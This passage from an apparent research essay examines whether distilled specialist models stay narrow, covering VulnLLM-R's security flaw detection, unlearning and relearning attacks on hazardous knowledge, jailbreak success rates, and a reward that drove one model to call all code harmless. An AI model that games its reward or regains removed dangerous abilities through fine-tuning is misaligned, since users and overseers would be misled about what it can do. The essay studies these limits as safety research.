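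Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions even when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own responses, and this happened at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each small batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model slightly. On this account, every later update trains it on responses from a model that differs slightly from its current version.

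The repair needed only ordinary chat prompts, with no company documents. The original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher and scored the specialist's responses. Instruction-following returned to 83%, and knowledge of the company rose by five points.

This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a specialist will stay narrow. Training for one job had changed the model's weights substantially, yet brief further training restored a general skill almost completely while preserving the model's ability to do that job. This was not a proper relearning test, because the model still had most of the skill before the repair and the researchers did not compare it with a model that had never learned to follow instructions. But anyone can download Qwen3-8B and use it as the teacher in the same way.

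### Reporting what a student loses

Li and colleagues' comparison lacked its most important column for a year, a common omission. In the position paper on what distillation loses, Wang calls the underlying habit the "retention assumption". Researchers see that a student matches its teacher on the main score, m(S) ≈ m(T), and conclude that it also matches on other abilities that matter for its intended use, cᵢ(S) ≈ cᵢ(T), although the first does not imply the second.

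Wang proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" with each student. In it, developers would state what the student is for, which score they used to judge it, which other abilities matter for that use, and how they tested those abilities on difficult cases. They would also list the losses they found and the ones they did not measure, and explain why they accept the remaining losses. Wang sets no universal limits, arguing that a loss of calibration might be harmless in a toy classifier but unacceptable in a medical assistant.

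One fair objection is that testing costs money and a developer with access only to a teacher's text cannot examine everything. Wang answers that a low-risk student needs only a short statement and that even a closed teacher can be tested through its behaviour. Another fair objection is that some differences from the teacher are improvements, but the statement has a place to record them.

The Qwen results show a gap in Wang's proposal, which compares the student with the teacher but not with the student before training. Kajitsuka and colleagues found the losses through that second comparison, and a statement that omits it could describe a damaged model as a successful small copy. A developer who claims that a specialist is bounded would also have to report which abilities it kept and whether the missing ones return after retraining, but Wang's template includes neither requirement.

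### Which students lose ability

The effect of student size is less simple than the FlanT5 results suggested. Very small students struggle with long reasoning and recover more slowly when given more of it. But in object counting, the 7-billion-parameter student lost the most because it was the best at the task to begin with.

The starting model probably matters more. Li and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics coped with long reasoning much better than the general model of the same size. Students without instruction training coped worse. However, a few thousand examples from another model can disrupt the habits of an instruction-trained model, and a base model may have little to lose and much to gain. After Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 400,000 of a teacher's reasoning examples, it scored 60% on AIME 2024.

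Of the training methods, repeatedly updating the student on a small set of the teacher's text carries the clearest risk. On-policy distillation seems gentler, and it repaired damage in the one experiment that tested this. But it isn't guaranteed to work. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, from Apple, reports that the best set-up depends on the student's capacity and the task, and that no set-up works everywhere.

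The last condition is the choice of test. Someone who tested Yu and colleagues' student only on science would think it had broadly improved, while someone who tested it only on following instructions would think it was very slightly impaired. None of these studies tested a maths student on a wide range of unrelated subjects before and after training, so it is still unknown how much a current student typically loses outside its field. The losses that researchers have measured are too erratic to serve as a safeguard, because they can weaken the student's specialty and leave intact the abilities a developer would prefer to remove.

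## VulnLLM-R: a seven-billion-parameter model for finding security flaws

Unlike the arithmetic and mathematics students, which were mainly experiments, VulnLLM-R is a specialist that somebody might want to use. This 7-billion-parameter model reads source code and judges whether it contains a security flaw. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that general models have abilities that finding flaws doesn't require, such as solving maths problems and processing images, and that a small model could do this one job better and more cheaply. They tested how well the model finds flaws thoroughly, but did not test whether it had lost the unneeded abilities.

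### The student and its teachers

The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-trained general model, so it started with plenty of ability outside computer security. It comes from the same series as Li and colleagues' maths student models.

VulnLLM-R had two main teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 comes from a different company and is roughly a hundred times larger than the student. QwQ-32B is more closely related, because Alibaba made both it and the student, and *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) treats it as the reasoning model of the Qwen2.5 family. But the student's weight matrices differ in size from those of both teachers, so it cannot have started from the same weights as either.

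### Thirteen thousand pieces of code

Nie and colleagues assembled about 13,000 training samples in Python, C and C++, roughly half of them with a flaw. Each flawed sample has a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaw types. CWE-22, for instance, is path traversal, which lets an attacker read files outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in.

Many of the harmless samples are patched versions of the flawed ones. An early attempt used only patched versions, and the student learned shortcuts because a patch often adds only a line or two. Some patches also failed to fix the flaw. The researchers therefore added ordinary functions that had never had a known flaw. They also cleaned up Juliet, a US government test suite whose functions have names like "good" and "bad".

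Both teachers then examined every sample eight times. The researchers threw out each rollout with a wrong verdict and kept the shortest correct one. Earlier researchers distilling mathematics and general coding had found this kind of filter unnecessary, because a student could learn the structure of good reasoning even from a wrong answer. Nie and colleagues think security needs the filter because a small model knows too little about the subject beforehand and will absorb the teacher's mistakes.

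The filter can accept lucky guesses on harmless functions. A teacher that answered yes or no at random would label one correctly at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time, and keeping the shortest correct rollout could favour a lucky guess over a careful analysis. Guessing is less likely to succeed on flawed samples, because the teacher must also name the right type of flaw.

The teachers failed on most of the samples. The researchers wrote 73 short pieces of guidance covering 19 types of flaw that the teachers often misjudged. In one, they told the teacher to check that a divisor cannot be zero, and in another, to check that a program never uses memory after releasing it. With this guidance in the prompt, the teachers got enough extra samples right to enlarge the training set by about 30%.

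The researchers deleted the guidance from the prompts before training the student. The student therefore trained only on the code and the guided reasoning, and had to learn to reason that way without the guidance.

The student was trained first on the full rollouts, then on versions that DeepSeek-R1 had shortened by cutting repeated checks and irrelevant detail. The finished model's answers average 362 tokens.

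Adding general reasoning examples in maths, science and coding did not improve the student, perhaps because it had already seen so much similar material. Reinforcement learning after distillation made the model worse. It earned the top reward only for naming the exact flaw type and lost reward for getting it wrong, so it drifted towards calling everything harmless. This is a serious fault in a security model, and it came from the developers' reward rather than from a teacher.

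### Beating the teachers

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real flaws it catches). With precision P and recall R, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A detection counted as right only if the model also named the correct flaw type.

On this measure VulnLLM-R beat both of its teachers in every language. It also beat two commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Infer, which look for flaws by applying fixed rules to source code without running it. The commercial models date from the first half of 2025, and newer models have long since replaced them.

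The student was trained on data better than its teachers' usual work, which helps explain how it can beat them. The data consisted of each teacher's best attempt out of eight, with the wrong verdicts removed and human expertise added, so the student learned from the correct answers as well as from the teachers.

The table shows F1 for the finished model and two variants. One variant learned to give a verdict with no reasoning. The other learned from the teachers' reasoning without the filter, guidance or shortening. "Unseen" flaw types were absent from the training data.

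| Version | Python, all | Python, unseen | C, all | C, unseen | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Verdict only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Raw reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

The variant that never reasons did better on the full Python and C test sets and fell behind only on unseen flaw types and on Java. These results support a narrower claim than Nie and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning is necessary. Where reasoning did help, the advantage seems to come from combining it with careful filtering, not from reasoning alone, because the variant trained on raw reasoning did worst of all on unseen C flaws.

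*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in other models. Training with explicit reasoning lowered F1 in almost every comparison, in one case from 65.5% to 52.7%. But when the researchers altered the test code, models trained without reasoning lost 3.9 to 7.2 points, while those trained with it mostly lost about one point or less. The models trained without reasoning may have learned surface patterns that work well on familiar code.

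The exact scores warrant some caution. The Python test has only 142 samples. In a separate comparison in the paper, VulnLLM-R scored 0.601 on C and C++, well below the 0.737 above, and the paper does not explain the difference. That comparison also suggests that size still matters, since a 32-billion-parameter student trained in the same way scored 0.683 on C and C++.

### A language nobody taught it

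The Java result is the most interesting for anyone who hopes to limit what a specialist model can do. The model scored highest on Java, even though its training data contained no Java at this stage.

Part of the Java result is probably an artefact. All the Java samples come from Juliet, and the student had already trained on Juliet exercises in the same style, written in C and C++. The Qwen model did poorly before Nie and colleagues trained it, which they take as evidence that the skill came from their training and not from prior knowledge.

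More likely, the student could already read Java, and the training taught it what to look for. A developer who wanted a model that checked only Python and C would have got one that checked Java too, much as Hinton's student recognised threes without having seen any in training.

### From single functions to whole projects

A function's code alone is often not enough to tell whether it has a security flaw. Nie and colleagues therefore built an agent, a program that runs the model repeatedly and lets it use tools. For each function in a project, the agent gives the model the code along three randomly chosen paths the program could take to reach that function. The model can then request any other function by name.

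To teach the student to use these tools, the researchers fine-tuned it on rollouts from a third teacher, o3, which handled tools better than the two open teachers. They again excluded rollouts with wrong verdicts.

The researchers tested the agent on five modified versions of real projects from a US government competition, with 25 flaws in all. CodeQL found two. Fuzzers, which feed a running program altered inputs until it crashes, found relatively few in 24 hours, while VulnLLM-R finished each project within an hour. In the same agent, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found somewhat more flaws than VulnLLM-R but raised many more false alarms. Claude flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions in one project, FreeRDP. A model gets credit for finding a flaw if it flags any function that the official patch changed, so a model that flags more than half of the functions will find many flaws by luck.

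VulnLLM-R missed flaws mainly in Nginx, a widely used web server. The two commercial models sometimes identified these flaws without seeing the relevant code, apparently because they already knew how Nginx works. Nie and colleagues suspect that the answers had leaked into those models' training data. They may be right, but a human expert would also use what they knew about Nginx, so general knowledge may be useful for this job.

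The agent also found 15 previously unknown flaws in the current versions of five popular projects. This is the best evidence that the model is useful in practice, but the paper reports it only in the introduction and does not list the flaws or describe how serious they were.

### Telling broken code from repaired code

An F1 score can be misleading because a model can get a respectable one while ignoring the code, as Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) show in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. If half the samples are flawed and a model flags each sample with probability p, regardless of the code, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + 2p). A model that flags everything therefore scores 0.67.

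They prefer to test models on pairs of functions, one flawed and the other its repaired version. A model gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second, so a model that flags everything scores zero. A model that flags functions at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right on average, but it also reverses both answers on the same share of pairs. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives it a net score of zero.

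Cichoń and Dmitruk ran 68 models, including VulnLLM-R, on 1,000 such pairs. VulnLLM-R got 7% of the pairs right, its teacher DeepSeek-R1 got 17%, and Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size as VulnLLM-R, got 22%. Their net scores were 0.05, 0.13 and 0.12, respectively. VulnLLM-R flagged both versions in 61% of the pairs with readable verdicts.

Some of this is due to answer format. The prompt asked for a verdict line in fixed wording, but in 27% of its answers VulnLLM-R used the wording from its training instead. When another model extracted the verdicts from the answers, VulnLLM-R's share of correct pairs rose to 12%. Fu and colleagues' arithmetic student models seem to have had the same problem to a much greater degree.

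The test also differed from the work VulnLLM-R was designed for, because the models saw a single function without its surrounding code, and some functions are impossible to judge without it. But about four-fifths of the pairs came from two collections that had also supplied training data for VulnLLM-R, which, if anything, should have helped it. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not among the 68 models, so the test cannot show whether distillation improved or harmed the student.

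Other models also scored poorly. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was indistinguishable from zero, and the best reached only 0.22. VulnLLM-R had the highest net score of the seven security specialists. The models usually gave the same verdict on both versions, as though they were reacting to the code's general appearance rather than the flaw. *ChainVul* (2026), a newer benchmark, describes the real-world effectiveness of such detectors as unclear and warns that their reports may rest on incomplete reasoning.

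VulnLLM-R's F1 scores don't seem to come simply from flagging everything, because Nie and colleagues required the right flaw type. But its skill seems more fragile than those scores suggest, because it fell behind a general model of similar size when the prompt and test changed.

### Specialists from IBM and SuperIntel

CyberPal 2.0, which IBM researchers first described in October 2025, is a family of four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. It covers other security work, such as matching reported flaws to their underlying causes and answering questions about known threats.

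In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) started from three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and used the larger gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. The teacher mostly rewrote existing answers instead of composing new ones. It expanded each answer into explicit steps that human experts had laid out for that kind of task, and added evidence from web searches.

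Averaged over nine security benchmarks, the models beat their ordinary versions by 7 to 14 points. The 14-billion-parameter model made the largest gain on any one benchmark, 34 points, in judging whether two security records, such as a specific flaw and a flaw type, are related. The smallest model's score at matching flaws to causes rose from 50% to 81%. Three of the four models also beat their teacher's average of 74.2. When Levi and colleagues replaced the teacher with a model from Meta, the smallest student's average fell only from 72.7 to 72.3, which suggests that much of the gain came from the expert-written steps and the source material.

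In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) go further and call for "vertical foundation models", meaning large models built for a single industry. The researchers all work for SuperIntel, whose own model came first in their comparison. That model is a specialist, but with 80 billion parameters it is not small.

SuperIntel tested its model against six commercial models on 150 samples from the VulnLLM-R benchmark, but did not include VulnLLM-R itself. SuperIntel's model raised false alarms on 9.7% of the harmless samples, compared with 15% to 46% for the others. It also had the highest F1 score, 0.873, followed by OpenAI's Codex 5.3 at 0.833. But it caught only two more flaws than Codex and raised four fewer false alarms, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry. The company had also trained it to answer "harmless" when unsure. Four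 of the six commercial models caught more of the real flaws, and for some users a missed flaw is worse than a false alarm.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access that had found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in widely used software. AISLE, a company that sells AI security services, thought defenders did not need such a model for much of their work.

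In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code and gave it to much cheaper models. All eight detected the showcase flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. One model explained it completely, while another rated the code as robust.

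After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Of the six models he tested on it three times each, one reported it as safe every time and three never did. Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same pattern across their 1,000 pairs. Detecting a flaw is less impressive if the model also reports one in the corrected version.

Fort acknowledges the other main limitation, that the models received the right function and often a hint. Someone searching a real codebase has neither. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another security company, tested how much this matters by giving five models the entire file containing each of the two flaws and asking them to find the problem. Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and none of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct account. The models did much better when they saw only the relevant function, though they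 were still unreliable on the OpenBSD flaw.

The five models were all large, three of them closed and two that Semgrep counts as open, so the results don't show how a small one would do at the same search, but they do show that choosing where to look is a large part of the difficulty. VulnLLM-R's agent avoids that choice by examining every function a program can reach, which is feasible because the model is cheap to run. Fort similarly argues for using many cheap models widely. However, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms over thousands of functions.

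Semgrep later ran a broader test, reported in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), on four real codebases with 144 confirmed flaws of one kind, in which a program lets one user reach another user's data. The open models found between 7% and 24% of them, and the best closed model found 38%. The surrounding software made a larger difference. One OpenAI model found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best set-up as in its worst. Semgrep sells such software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but AISLE's experience also supports it. According to Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the company's full system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

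The cheap models in Fort's experiment are general models that nobody had distilled into security specialists, and some, such as DeepSeek-R1, are not small. Their success therefore provides little support for distilled specialists and, if anything, weakens the case for them, because a defender may be able to use a cheap general model without modifying it. Real systems do use specialists, however. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE combines commercial models with open ones that it has fine-tuned on its own security expertise.

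### Defensive specialists and general attackers

Drexler imagined specialised security services that could hold hostile AI systems in check. But an attacker has no reason to accept a specialist model's limits and can use the best general model available.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared freely downloadable, or open, models with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two leading open models of mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI used 70 short tasks that test particular skills, and simulated networks that test whether a model can carry out a long operation unaided. The gap was wider on the long operations, although AISI considers that evidence weaker. AISI also warns that open models may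 not match the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Nobody has tested a defensive specialist against a general attacker, and the available scores can't predict the result, because VulnLLM-R gives verdicts on code, whereas AISI's simulations require planning across many steps. A specialist could still be worth having, because a defender who repairs a flaw before an attacker uses it doesn't need to be the better planner. Defenders also have the source code and can run a cheap model on every change to it.

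Both attackers and defenders can use VulnLLM-R to find flaws, because anyone can download it and its verdict doesn't depend on who runs it. Its narrow focus reduces the computing power it needs but doesn't restrict who benefits.

### Is VulnLLM-R bounded?

Nie and colleagues measured in-domain skill in detail. On the three questions that define a bounded specialist, they report nothing.

The first is whether off-domain ability is low. VulnLLM-R was not tested on chemistry, French or even ordinary programming. Levi and colleagues likewise state that they evaluated CyberPal only on cybersecurity benchmarks. VulnLLM-R tends to answer in its training format, so it might score low on a general exam because of that format rather than a lack of ability.

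The paper does not include a relearning test either. Since the student began as a capable general model, it may well retain some of its old abilities in latent form. That possibility matters for the claim that distillation produces a narrower model. It hardly matters for misuse, because anyone who wants a general model of this size can download the original Qwen.

No one checked whether the student inherited other traits from its teachers, either. The filter checked the teachers' verdicts, so it would have kept examples with correct verdicts whatever other traits they carried. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B differed in their balance of false alarms and missed flaws, and Nie and colleagues mixed their rollouts partly to even this out, which hints that students pick up their teachers' tendencies as judges. That is ordinary learning from relevant examples. It doesn't show whether unrelated traits could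 also have passed from DeepSeek-R1 or o3, which come from different model families than the student.

The missing tests would be fairly easy to run, because Nie and colleagues also trained two students from the same Qwen model, one on DeepSeek-R1's rollouts alone and the other on QwQ-32B's alone. Comparing these students with each other and with the original Qwen model would show whether each had come to resemble its teacher in anything besides how it judges code.

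## Removing an ability by distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues ran a relearning test, which nobody has run on VulnLLM-R, on small models they had built for the purpose. Their results are the best evidence so far that distillation can set a real limit on what a student can do. But the limit held only when the student started from random or badly damaged weights, and domain specialists rarely start that way.

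### Why unlearned abilities come back

Machine unlearning means trying to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a trained model, such as knowledge useful for building a weapon, without retraining it from scratch. A developer usually collects a forget set, with examples of the unwanted ability, and a retain set, with examples of abilities to keep. The developer then fine-tunes the model to do worse on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady.

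After unlearning, a model seems to lack the ability, but a little more fine-tuning usually brings it back. In a study by Deeb and Roger, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), one common unlearning method leaves the model at the bottom of a narrow dip in the loss, so a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning.

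*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by the study's lead author, offers a broader explanation. The same weights in a network support many behaviours, so an unlearning method that preserves all the other behaviours cannot change those weights much. It mostly cuts the connection between a question and the structure that would answer it, and fine-tuning reconnects the two. The essay presents this as an intuition with empirical support, not a proof.

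Ordinary fine-tuning can also hide knowledge. In the transformer that Palit and colleagues studied, recall of old facts collapsed, then partly recovered while the model was still training only on new facts. Recall later declined again, slowly and permanently. In this experiment, fine-tuning hid the old knowledge much faster than it destroyed it.

### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues began with the best possible outcome of unlearning, a model whose outputs match those of a model that never had the ability.

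The researchers trained two 100-million-parameter models from scratch. One was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other, which they call the oracle, on only the English. They also trained two 300-million-parameter models on arithmetic mixed with English text. One learned all four operations, and its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

Each oracle then taught two students with the same architecture. One student started as the full model, which already had the unwanted ability, and the other started with random weights. Both learned to match the oracle's probabilities on all the text, including the Korean. The oracle predicts Korean badly, so both students learned to do the same, and by the end of training their divergence from the oracle was close to zero.

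The researchers then tested relearning by fine-tuning both students and the oracle for 500 steps on the missing material, about 8 million tokens in the Korean case and 2 million in the arithmetic case. They tried ten learning rates and judged each model by the one that restored the ability best. The student that had started as the full model relearned quickly, while the student that had started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate.

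The oracle's own progress shows how much 500 steps can teach from nothing. In arithmetic, it reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division.

### Suppressing the teacher first

A developer who already had an oracle would use it, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with something easier to get, the full model after ordinary unlearning. They tried three unlearning methods.

Gradient difference minimises L(retain) − L(forget), where L is the usual prediction loss, so it trains the model to predict the forget set as badly as possible. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations for forget examples in a random direction and keeps those for retain examples near their original values.

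MaxEnt suppressed the unwanted abilities almost completely. Accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 86.8% to 1.3%, although accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to 79.5%. In the language models, the loss on English barely changed, while the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4 nats per token, about what guessing tokens uniformly at random from the tokenizer's vocabulary would give.

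The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a new one with random weights, a procedure they call unlearn-and-distill. For every method, in both settings, the distilled model relearned more slowly than the model that had only gone through unlearning. In some cases it relearned almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The weakest result was RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was already poor. It had kept only 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and still got 6.8% on the unwanted ones.

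The main practical advantage over filtering is that far less text has to be labelled. To filter a corpus, a developer has to sort all of it into wanted and unwanted text. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the text used for distillation needed none.

Suppression can still fail without anyone noticing. In their summary of the work, Lee and colleagues describe a teacher trained on simple children's stories that had unlearned how to tell stories involving trees. Its student relearned the ability easily, apparently because traces of it remained in the teacher's probabilities.

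They give the example of a teacher that knows a company has data centres in two towns, one of which the developer wants to keep secret. Deleting every sentence about the secret data centre is not enough. When a harmless sentence reaches the words "the company's data centre is in", an unsuppressed teacher gives both towns a high probability, and the student learns both. Hinton's digit student learned about threes in a similar way. In a preliminary experiment, a student learned an unwanted ability this way even though the researchers had removed all examples of it from the distillation text. Removing the examples did work for English and Korean, which rarely share a context.

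Fabien Roger, who also works on unlearning, questioned whether the suppressed teacher adds much. He suspected that a model treated with RMU just detects harmful-looking text, produces noise on it, and otherwise behaves normally. If so, a developer could use little compute to train a classifier on the same few labels and skip the tokens it flags. The researchers replied that small differences in the teacher's probabilities on harmless text are probably important, but they had not tested this. The data-centre example supports their reply, though the story about trees gives Roger some support because the suppressed teacher leaked there too.

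### Damaging the weights part of the way

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for something between that and ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), makes the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. Each weight changes according to

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

where α sets how much of the old weight to discard, β sets the size of the noise, and the noise is a random number of the sort used to initialise a new network. Take a weight of 0.50 with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.2. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.200 + 0.012 = 0.212. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and in the experiments α mattered much more than β. With α and β both at 1, nothing of the old weight remains and the student starts fresh.

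The damaged copy then learns from the undamaged suppressed model until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. The researchers scored robustness on a scale where 0 is no better than plain unlearning and 1 is as good as filtering the data and retraining. More damage led to more robustness but required more compute. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 before robustness improved much.

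At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used only 60 to 80% as much compute. It was also more robust over 500 steps of relearning than several earlier methods designed to resist relearning attacks.

Saving 20 to 40% of the compute is modest, though, and weaker settings also take a lot of compute for the robustness they provide. Roger pointed out that getting halfway to the robustness of filtering took about 30% of the compute of training from scratch, when one might have hoped to get nearly all the way with 1%. The researchers thought their distillation might have been inefficient. They also suspected they had trained the original models too briefly, which would make retraining seem to need less compute than it normally does. A company that already distils its small models from scratch would need little extra compute, since it would only have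 to add the unlearning step.

### Hazardous knowledge in Gemma

Korean and arithmetic have clearer boundaries than real hazardous knowledge, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

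UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration tested, in both biology and cybersecurity. But the model's score on MMLU, the academic exam, fell by about five points on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it showed in the earlier experiments.

The likely reason is that the student did not train for long enough. The researchers' budget allowed 300 million tokens of distillation, which is 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used to train the model. Because so little distillation could not repair heavy damage, they had to keep the damage light, at α = 0.25. The table shows how MMLU accuracy changed when they increased α.

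| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. An α of 0.6 had worked well for Korean, but recovery there took about 35% of the pretraining corpus. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what the researchers used. They expect a large developer could afford this, and they may be right, but the experiment does not show that UNDO would then work on a model of this kind.

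### What a domain student keeps

The oracle experiment suggests that the arithmetic, mathematics and security students kept much of what their pretrained starting models could do, regardless of what their teachers left out.

Ordinary specialists should, if anything, keep more of their other abilities than the student that relearned Korean. That student's training included a billion tokens of Korean text that it was explicitly trained to predict badly, and it still relearned the language quickly. Ordinary specialist training has no such target, so even Fu and colleagues' arithmetic students may have kept much of their general reasoning. This is an inference from small models to larger ones, and long training could also permanently erase some knowledge, as it did in Palit and colleagues' transformer.

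Evidence from larger specialists supports this. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by further training general models on very large amounts of code or mathematics. They forgot only a low to moderate amount of general knowledge, though the mathematics models forgot more than the coding models. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt reduced the apparent loss, so some of the knowledge was still there but harder to retrieve.

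A student that shares its teacher's starting weights can gain an ability that doesn't appear in its training text. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tried to build something very close to a bounded specialist without training a fresh model. To make general models forget everything except medicine, they fine-tuned them on medical examples while pushing their predictions on text the models had generated towards a uniform distribution. The table gives scores in percent before and after this training. "Jailbreaks" is the share of harmful requests that succeeded when disguised to get around a model's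 refusals.

| Model | Medical exams | Jailbreaks | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 36.7 → 36.1 | 52.5 → 0.0 | 13.1 → 0.5 | 31.3 → 24.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 42.9 → 44.7 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 18.5 → 0.0 | 39.3 → 29.8 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 33.9 → 35.4 | 14.2 → 0.0 | 42.7 → 1.1 | 34.5 → 24.0 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 50.6 → 47.5 | 29.2 → 0.3 | 71.3 → 0.4 | 44.2 → 23.1 |

On these scores alone, the models look like the bounded specialists people hope for. They are also much safer than models fine-tuned on medicine in the ordinary way, which in all four cases answered more of the plainly harmful questions than the original models did. But when Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of their models on just 400 ordinary instructions, the success rate of attacks rose to about 40%. They did not report whether the model also regained its arithmetic ability. They recommend the method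 only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards, which rules out any model that people can download.

Sasaki and colleagues also trained a model with random weights on the medical or mathematical examples alone. It scored nearly zero because it had never learned to produce language. The main obstacle to a fresh specialist is that a model needs a great deal of general text to learn to write about medicine or code, and it will pick up general abilities from that text. Lee and colleagues' fresh students learned English from an entire pretraining corpus and lacked only one ability, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

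Unlearn-and-distill can remove a named ability, but removing everything outside a field is a larger task. One reader asked Lee and colleagues whether a developer could unlearn everything unrelated to accounting and end up with a model that was "just an accountant". They replied that this would be complicated, because unwanted abilities do not always come from text that is recognisably about them.

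### Leaving the ability out from the start

Nobody seems to have repeated unlearn-and-distill on a much larger model. The nearest follow-up is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two of the original researchers, Addie Foote and Alex Cloud. Their method adds a small group of neurons to each layer for every risky subject. When the model trains on virology, for instance, most of the learning happens in the virology neurons, which the developer can delete later.

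Roland and colleagues tested this on models of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subjects. A model that had undergone MaxEnt unlearning recovered almost to the level of one trained on everything. Models whose extra neurons had been removed resisted relearning well, as did models trained on filtered data. This confirms the first half of Lee and colleagues' argument in models eight times the size of Lee's language models, but Roland and colleagues did not test a distilled student.

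LoRA also did well, in a setup that a specialist's developer could copy. The researchers trained a base model on filtered text and put each risky subject in a separate LoRA adapter, so deleting the adapters left only the filtered base. An ordinary LoRA specialist is instead built on the full general model.

Filtering the pretraining data has the strongest record against determined retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, nearly 40 times as many tokens as in the Korean test. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet developed for models that anyone can download. Newer unlearning methods, such as the one in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*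 (2026), reduce how much a model relearns on WMDP and require far less compute than building a new model.

A model that never learned an ability may still be able to acquire it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 7 billion parameters, but warns that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from examples in a user's prompt. A student distilled into fresh weights would have the same weakness, but Lee and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

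## A preference passed on through lists of numbers

The third question about a bounded specialist is whether it has picked up unwanted traits from its teacher. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from teacher to student through data unrelated to it. The standard demonstration, from 2025, uses lists of numbers.

### Ten thousand lists of numbers

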